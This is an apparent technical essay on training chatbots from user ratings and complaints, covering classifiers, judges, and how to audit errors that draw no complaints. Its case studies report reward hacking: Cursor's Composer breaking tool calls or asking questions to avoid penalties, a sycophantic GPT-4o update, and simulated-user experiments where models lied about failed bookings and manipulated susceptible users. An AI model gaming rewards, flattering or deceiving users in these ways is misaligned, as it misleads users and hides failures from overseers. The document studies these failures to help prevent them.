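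This system used fewer than 20,000 choices to match conventional training on 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the models after every 64 prompts, not from better questions. A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated the people choosing.

Comparisons always supply negatives, but earlier versions of online training still deteriorated badly after a certain number of batches. The update raised the probability of one reply in each pair and lowered that of the other, using equal and opposite weights. When Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both weights, the deterioration stopped. Training can therefore be unstable even with a perfectly balanced supply of negatives.

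Developers can avoid showing alternative replies to users by sending them to paid raters instead. The cost depends on which replies the raters read. If 1% of ordinary replies are bad, raters must read 100,000 to find 1,000 bad ones. Developers can narrow the search by using a feedback predictor or by focusing on prompts that the model handles poorly. For example, suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on a task that makes up 4% of prompts, and 99.8% of the time on everything else. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but one in five of its replies on the difficult task is bad.

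The table compares what it takes to find 1,000 bad replies. It uses the rating rates from BlenderBot 3. For flagged replies, it uses the earlier hypothetical predictor, whose flags were right 18.9% of the time.

| Method | Replies needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for users' thumbs-down | 1.7 million | Some 20,000 thumbs-down on good replies arrive too |
| Give users random replies | 17,200 | Users get useless answers, and the failures are trivial |
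| Raters read ordinary replies | 100,000 | Labour |
| Raters read flagged replies | 5,300 | Failures that the predictor cannot recognise stay hidden |
| Raters read replies to difficult prompts | 5,000 | All the failures come from one kind of task |

The last two methods are by far the cheapest, but both produce skewed samples. Raters who work on difficult prompts should also label good replies to those prompts, or a predictor may learn to give replies low scores just because the prompt is difficult. A small random sample of ordinary replies helps catch failures the predictor misses.

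### Guessing ratings from the next message

A satisfaction classifier labels unrated replies by predicting users' feedback. The user's next message is often its most useful input, since a message like "What are you talking about?" is better evidence about the previous reply than the text of that reply.

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" on this idea in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. Crowdworkers chatted with it and rated its replies from 1 to 5. The team counted a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, discarded the 2s, and trained a classifier on 1,000 examples to estimate satisfaction. Whenever the estimate fell below 0.5, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It then learned to predict the users' answers, much as in forward prediction. If the user seemed satisfied, it learned to imitate the user's message,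 which works in small talk because both sides have the same role.

Each model had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. A model trained on 20,000 messages between humans scored 30.3%, and adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 human messages, adding the new examples raised the score only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. When the team retrained the chatbot halfway through the collection, fresh answers helped 0.4 points more than old ones. But imitating the chatbot's own replies lowered the score from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the classifier had approved them.

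The classifier caught 84% of the dissatisfied messages, and 84% of the messages it flagged were dissatisfied. But the chatbot was weak, and about 38% of the test examples were dissatisfied, an estimate based on a crude rule that flagged nearly every example. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about one in ten satisfied messages. Precision falls as negatives become rarer, so if 1% of users were dissatisfied, only about 8% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and most of the chatbot's apologies would be for good replies. A version trained on 40,000 ratings would do better, but only about 28% of its flags would be correct.

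In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe Juicer, a later system that also repairs the bad replies it finds. They hid the ratings of 80% of the training replies in a fully rated set of conversations containing about 39,000 chatbot replies. A classifier predicted the hidden ratings. A second model then rewrote each bad reply using the user's explanation of what was wrong, and the chatbot trained on the results. Its share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 41.9%, and to 45.5% when DIRECTOR also learned from the bad replies. With all the original ratings, the best comparable method reached 47.0%.

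The inferred labels replaced most of the hidden ones, but under favourable conditions. The hidden ratings were a random sample, whereas real users choose what to rate, and every bad reply came with a written explanation. The classifier's balanced accuracy was about 95% with the next message and 75% without it. It fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, on 923 replies from the public BlenderBot 3 website, where users didn't have to explain their ratings. Some of the drop occurred because the classifier wasn't trained on data from that website.

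Other behaviour gives weaker hints. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowdworkers over 1,336 questions. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, but few people would agree to have a chatbot track their gaze. Clicks and copied text are easier to record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, caution that such data contain no definite negatives, because a user may not copy a good reply. Users are also more likely to react to some replies than to others. Their method infers negatives by estimating and correcting for both effects.

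### Learning from written complaints

Written complaints are much more common than thumbs-down ratings, and language models can now extract them from millions of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* counts 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts with feedback, a broad category that includes clarified requests. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share is 83%.

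The method turns each complaint into a training pair: Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the disappointing reply using the complaint, and the model is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. A language-model judge compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%, compared with 46.3% when the rewriting model saw neither the complaint nor the first reply. In a study with ten people, the trained model, given a summary of each user's preferences, beat the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

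Most of this gain depended on a filter that used a reward model to remove poor prompts and rewrites that were worse than the originals. Without the filter, the improvement on real users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The team also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. Users had complained about the original replies, so some of the new "bad" replies may not have had the same faults.

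*WildReward* uses the complaints to train a reward model. A language model sorts users' next messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the pipeline discards the neutral ones. This leaves 186,000 examples with levels 1 to 4. The reward for a reply *x* is the expected level:

R(*x*) = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

Positive messages were the scarce class here, so the team searched the neutral messages for likely approval and added 12,310 of them to the positive class, increasing it by 29%.

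They also corrected 572 complaints about justified refusals, only 0.3% of the data. In tests where the right choice was to refuse a sensitive request, the correction raised the accuracy of the smaller of their two reward models from 28.5% to 90.4%. A few hundred mistaken complaints can evidently determine how a reward model treats a whole class of requests. But accuracy on harmless requests, where the right choice was to help, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction therefore made the model more favourable to refusals in general, not just better at recognising justified ones.

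The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test of resistance to superficial style, while the better of two 70-billion-parameter reward models scored 54.0%. It trailed them on another standard test, at 86.0% against 95.1%. Training Llama-3.1-8B with it on fresh replies raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Training on replies collected beforehand raised the average only to 58.6, which also suggests that current examples are more useful than old ones.

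*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* is much less encouraging. It compares GPT-4o-mini's detections of feedback with the paper's own labels for every user turn in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of its detections were false. The paper then uses automatically detected feedback from WildChat to train two 7-billion-parameter models. Most runs trained the models to imitate new answers by GPT-4o-mini. MT-Bench contains short questions, and WildBench contains longer and harder ones.

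| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original replies with inferred ratings (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Same prompts, answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

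Using the content of the complaints gave the best results on short questions. On long questions, it gave the worst results of the runs with new answers. This may be because complaints teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which hurts when the prompt already states everything. Inferred ratings alone helped Mistral, the weaker model, but hardly changed Vicuna.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The imitation runs contain no negative examples, so only the KTO row tests the use of complaints as negatives. That run had no quality filter like the one that mattered so much in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Positive feedback needs filtering too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts whose replies earned praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praise a chatbot for fulfilling requests it should refuse.

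### Bad replies made on purpose

Developers can also take a good reply and damage it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe four recipes, which they used for testing and not for training:

- Swap cause and effect, so that higher interest rates force up inflation instead of responding to it.
- Delete a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts.
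- Replace a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one.
- Reverse a logical step, such as turning "true" into "false".

A language model can produce negative examples by making one part of a good reply worse and leaving the rest unchanged. This provides as many negatives as needed without showing users bad answers. Each negative is paired with a good reply on the same subject, so a predictor cannot use the topic to tell them apart.

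The labels aren't always right, however. Annotators confirmed that the damage had made the reply invalid in 92% of 64 technical examples but only 59% of 32 creative ones, since a story can still work after a name is changed. The faults also come from the editor rather than the chatbot, so a predictor trained on them may become good at finding swapped names but still miss, say, plausible but outdated advice. Planted faults are best used to keep a predictor from losing its ability to detect errors, but they can't show which errors the current chatbot makes.

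### Replacing users with a judge

A language-model judge can give negative ratings to replies the chatbot has sent to users. It can read every conversation, costs far less than a human rater, and keeps rating after users lose interest. If it reliably found the chatbot's remaining mistakes, the shortage of thumbs-down ratings would hardly matter.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revise faulty replies twice, once with a user's complaint and once without, and used a separate model to check whether each revision had fixed the fault. Gemini fixed 89% of the faults with real complaints and 70% without them, while Qwen fixed 53% with them and 26% without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged which revision was better without seeing the complaint. The table covers only cases where the revision with the complaint had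 fixed the fault and the other had not.

| Faults and revising model | Cases | Judge chose the fixed reply | Judge chose the unfixed reply | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, Qwen | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge did worst on faults that Gemini could not fix unaided. Revisions made without a complaint more often polished the style, and the judge seems to have scored them higher for it.

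The title's claim that language models cannot detect what users notice is too strong. When the judge saw a damaged reply beside the intact original, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. It failed when two revisions differed in many ways and the fault was only one of the differences. The figures for real complaints are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge may have been right in some of those cases. The check was much more reliable for planted faults, with a kappa of 0.81, but those complaints were written by a language model that knew the fault. Those cases therefore show that the judge overlooks errors, but not that users would notice them. The team also did not train a model on either signal.

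Retraining a chatbot with a judge that shares its weaknesses leaves those weaknesses in place. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 mistakes, 80 of them ordinary and 20 in a blind spot it shares with the judge. The judge catches 95% of the ordinary mistakes but only 30% of those in the blind spot. If training removes every mistake the judge catches, 4 ordinary mistakes and 14 in the blind spot remain. The blind spot's share of all mistakes rises from 20% to 78%, and further rounds with the same judge will find fewer and fewer mistakes.

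A judge much stronger than the chatbot reduces this problem. When Qwen judged its own revisions of planted faults, it chose the fixed reply 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a small model can use a stronger model as the judge, but a company that trains one of the strongest models may not have a stronger one available.

A thumbs-down conveys only that a reply was wrong, but even that helps. Given only this information, Gemini fixed about 3 percentage points more of the planted faults than it did unaided, and Qwen fixed about 10 points more. Developers who rely on a judge for most of their negative examples therefore have good reason to keep collecting thumbs ratings. They can have experts confirm a sample of the complaints, then count how many of the confirmed bad replies the judge also marks down. The replies most worth a human rater's time are those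 that users disliked but the judge approved.

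## When complaints stop but the answers are no better

Thumbs-down ratings can become rarer because a chatbot makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes draw fewer complaints. The share of all replies that get a justified thumbs-down is the error rate multiplied by the chance that a bad reply draws one, so halving either factor halves their share. The table gives an example for a million replies, with an error rate of 10% and the complaint rate of 5.8% from the BlenderBot 3 estimates.

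| Situation | Bad replies | Chance that a bad reply gets a thumbs-down | Justified thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100,000 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| Half as many errors | 50,000 | 5.8% | 2,900 |
| Same errors, complaints half as likely | 100,000 | 2.9% | 2,900 |

Developers get the same number of negative examples in the last two rows, so they cannot tell the two cases apart by counting complaints. Retraining can also move a chatbot towards the case in the last row, because it favours replies that avoid bad ratings, whether or not they are good.

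### Broken tool calls at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they retrain Composer on users' reactions. They collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, convert users' responses into rewards, update the model and deploy it if it passes a set of tests. Each round takes about five hours, so almost all the data is on-policy, meaning it comes from the version of the model being updated.

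Composer makes tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as a request to open a file. At first, the team discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

A simple model shows how this can happen even if training never rewards a broken call. Suppose that Composer attempts a task with probability *p* and otherwise breaks a tool call. An attempt succeeds with probability *s* and earns +1, or fails and earns −1. Discarded examples have no effect, so the expected policy-gradient update to the log-odds of making an attempt is

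*p*(1 − *p*)(2*s* − 1)

This is negative when *s* is below one half. Failures make attempts less likely, and the lost probability goes to broken calls. If a broken call also earns −1, the update becomes

*p*(1 − *p*) × 2*s*

which is positive as long as success is possible at all. This was Cursor's fix: the team now includes broken calls as negative examples.

The fix has less effect on long tasks. Cursor notes in its account of a later model, Composer 2.5, that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. To correct such mistakes, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model, for that turn only, towards the probabilities that a teacher model gives with the hint in its context.

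Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking worse than editing, so the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they don't explain how.

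Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users and reports that edits remained in their code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Its post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The first two measures can also improve when a model avoids difficult work. Suppose a model makes one edit per request, and users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy requests and 50% of those on 20 hard ones, or 82 out of 100. If the model instead responds to every hard request with a question, users keep 72 edits out of 80. The rate rises from 82% to 90%, but users keep 10 fewer edits. The gains would be more convincing if Cursor had also published how often each version it compared made an edit.

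Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulated tasks do, because people who need to get work done are less forgiving. This is plausible for programmers, who soon notice that an edit is missing, but less so for users who enjoy a bad reply or can't see what is wrong with it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

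OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory of users and used fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

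A weighted average shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering version of a reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs have 30% of the weight in the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.05. If they have 50%, it raises the total by 0.05. Training switches from discouraging flattery to encouraging it once the weight on thumbs passes 40%, although neither signal has changed.

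OpenAI released the new version after it did well in offline tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. An A/B test that counts thumbs and return visits will favour a fault that users like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

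In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results were good.

Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs signal, the number of ratings or the size of the A/B gains. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change on its own or say whether thumbs-down ratings fell. So a reward based on thumbs ratings was part of the failure, but how much it contributed is unknown, and there is no sign that a shortage of negative ratings was involved.

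Sharma and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements for a different chatbot, Claude. They used a classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting a personal message that the user sends word for word. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got thumbs-up more often than average. The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

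Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data over roughly the same period that the share of thumbs-down ratings fell. This doesn't mean they caused the fall. In ordinary traffic, severe cases of even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But the two trends do show that ratings can improve while one kind of harm becomes more frequent.

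### Training on users who reward manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In most of them, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then retrained the model on them with KTO.

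This design rules out a shortage of negatives. The bottom sixteenth of conversations would count as disliked even if every user were delighted, so each round had equal numbers of positive and negative conversations. The model still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In the booking setting, the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drinking, gambling and other harmful habits in users who wanted approval for them.

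Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the team reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating everyone else properly. If a model can tell two groups apart, the best-rated reply for one group doesn't depend on the size of the other, though a smaller group supplies fewer examples to learn from.

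In those runs, the user's profile hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, but the model could use almost any clue to identify susceptible users. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by colour. In another, half of the users were susceptible and the opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to work out which users were susceptible during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest.

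The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data made little difference, even when it was 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them, which is harder to detect. This happened even though the filter could see the hidden tool errors and had been told that concealing them was deceptive. Using the removed conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls, was not clearly better than discarding them.

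Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as before. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

The numbers are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the settings are contrived. For example, simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then gave higher ratings.

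Later studies involved real people. In the Claude data, some risky conversations did get unusually good ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Neither study retrained a model on its users' ratings, so the evidence that training on gameable ratings leads to targeted manipulation still comes only from simulations.

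### Polite thanks for a failed purchase

Satisfaction classifiers, which infer approval from a user's next message, can misclassify a polite reply as a sign that the answer succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the consequences over 127 runs, most lasting 14 to 60 days and a few lasting a year. In each run, a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Every night, the program trained a small set of added weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted and on recent lessons from earlier days. This is mainly reward-based imitation, although retries of rejected attempts also supplied some pairs of better and worse attempts.

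Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which a test scores purchases from 0 to 100. The model started at about 13. With a judge that was given the true outcome, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after 7 days but 27 after 14.

Kongsilp then tried a separate classifier that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. The simulated users often gave up politely when the model bought nothing. One thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the classifier gave this failure its top score with a confidence of 0.92. In three of the five runs with this classifier, the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

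Across all 12 runs that collapsed on WebShop, the models completed a purchase on 4% of test tasks, compared with 19% before any training.

The cause was false positives, not scarce negatives, and this explains why the runs did not oscillate. In 2016, a collapsed network recovered because its errors drew negative replies. Here, many of the errors drew thanks, which the classifier turned into more lessons in failure. If a share *a* of attempts succeeds and the judge accepts a share *g* of the successes and *h* of the failures, the share of failures among the lessons is

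(1 − *a*)*h* / (*a·g* + (1 − *a*)*h*)

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. Failures then make up less than 1% of the lessons when 90% of attempts succeed, 32% when 15% succeed, and 89% when only 1% succeed. A judge with fixed error rates therefore harms a weak model much more than a good one, and each fall in accuracy makes the next batch of lessons worse. A chatbot that is already right most of the time is better protected than Kongsilp's small models were.

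Kongsilp's next classifier first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored only those that were. On recorded reactions, it classified 1.0% of polite complaints and messages from users giving up as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. It also classified fewer plain acceptances as success, 59% instead of 70%.

Four of the five runs with the new classifier scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 of runs that learned from the true outcome. The fifth had fallen to zero after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They had about 2 lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs that learned from the true outcome.

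Kongsilp leaves the cause open. A shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, but some earlier runs had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. A run that learns from the true outcome but gets only 2 lessons a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp has not yet tried it.

Across 97 of the runs, the share of lessons that were failures had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the score on day 14. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model can supply only failures. Among the 72 runs that did not learn from the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the runs began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reaction classifier learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned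 from anything.

Even a classifier that interprets users' reactions perfectly can't detect failures that the users don't know about. Kongsilp also tested the models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which success depends on a database that the customer can't see. The classifier interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, because customers had sincerely thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from true successes, the rate still fell to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other tasks.

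All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop users and chose how often they gave up politely. A larger language model labelled the new classifier's training data, following a guide that contained an example almost identical to the give-up that the old classifier had misclassified. The collapses are good evidence that a few false positives can ruin a small, inexperienced model, but they can't be used to estimate the risk for a large chatbot with real users.

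### What balancing and replay can still do

Balancing changes how much each rating counts but doesn't correct misleading ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to flattering replies more often than to frank ones, an ideal feedback predictor ranks the flattering replies higher. Balancing adds the same constant to the log-odds of a thumbs-up for every reply, so the flattering replies still rank higher. Williams and colleagues' model became manipulative even when trained on perfectly balanced data.

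Balancing can still help if the remaining complaints are accurate. Suppose most users can't tell that a booking has failed, but a few find out and press thumbs-down. Extra weight on their ratings makes it easier for a predictor to learn from them, but extra weight can't help if nobody finds out.

Replay works if users or graders correctly marked the same kind of failure in the past. A company that had stored complaints about excessive flattery could mix them into the training data for a new reward model. But Cursor could not have replayed broken tool calls as negatives while its program was throwing them away. Replay also preserves false positives. Each night, Kongsilp's program reused the 150 most recent training examples, about 40 to 50 shopping lessons, and a collapsed model kept training on its old failures. Before replaying stored ratings, developers should have someone check a sample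 of the positives as well as the negatives.

### Finding errors that draw no complaints

The most direct check is to grade a random sample of all replies, rated or not, and compare the error rates of successive versions. In the example that opens this section, 1,000 replies from the old version would contain about 100 bad ones. The same number from the new version would contain about 50 if the chatbot had improved and about 100 if only the complaints had fallen. Chance variation is around 7 to 10 replies, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. If the error rate had started at 1%, the new version's sample would contain about 5 bad replies in the first case and 10 in the second, and developers would need samples of about 10,000 replies to be as sure.

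The graders have to see more than the user saw, such as the tool's error message for a booking or the final state of the database for customer service. They also need to look at small groups separately. If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations includes about 20 with those users, too few to stand out among ordinary mistakes. Developers can take extra samples from personal advice and other areas where manipulation is more likely.

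Language models make much larger audits possible. Sharma and colleagues used them to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations, whether or not users had rated them. But the models made mistakes. A search for users who treated the chatbot as their master also flagged users who demanded that the chatbot call *them* master, so human graders should check a sample of the results.

Developers should also count the examples they discard. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 coding tasks. It succeeds on 95% of the 800 easy ones and 30% of the 200 hard ones, so it completes 820 and fails 180. If the next version breaks a tool call on 150 of the hard tasks, and the program discards those examples, the remaining data show 775 successes and 75 failures. The recorded failure rate has fallen from 18% to 9%, but the model has completed 45 fewer tasks. Developers can spot the problem because the number of discarded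 examples has risen from 0 to 150. The same count is useful for safety filters and for classifiers that ignore unclear reactions.

A third kind of change is a shift in the mix of replies, which can lower the complaint rate. Suppose that 4% of edits and 1% of clarifying questions draw a complaint. If the mix shifts from 90% edits and 10% questions to 60% and 40%, the overall complaint rate falls from 3.7% to 2.8%, although users are no happier with either type. Developers can spot this by tracking how common each type is and how users rate it. They can do the same for refusals, replies that agree with the user and replies that deliver bad news.

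Even within one type, complaints may fall because users have grown less willing to complain or because the faults have become harder to see. To tell which, developers can show the same users a few replies that graders have confirmed are bad, choosing ones with harmless faults and correcting them afterwards. If these replies also draw fewer complaints than similar replies once did, the users' reactions have changed.
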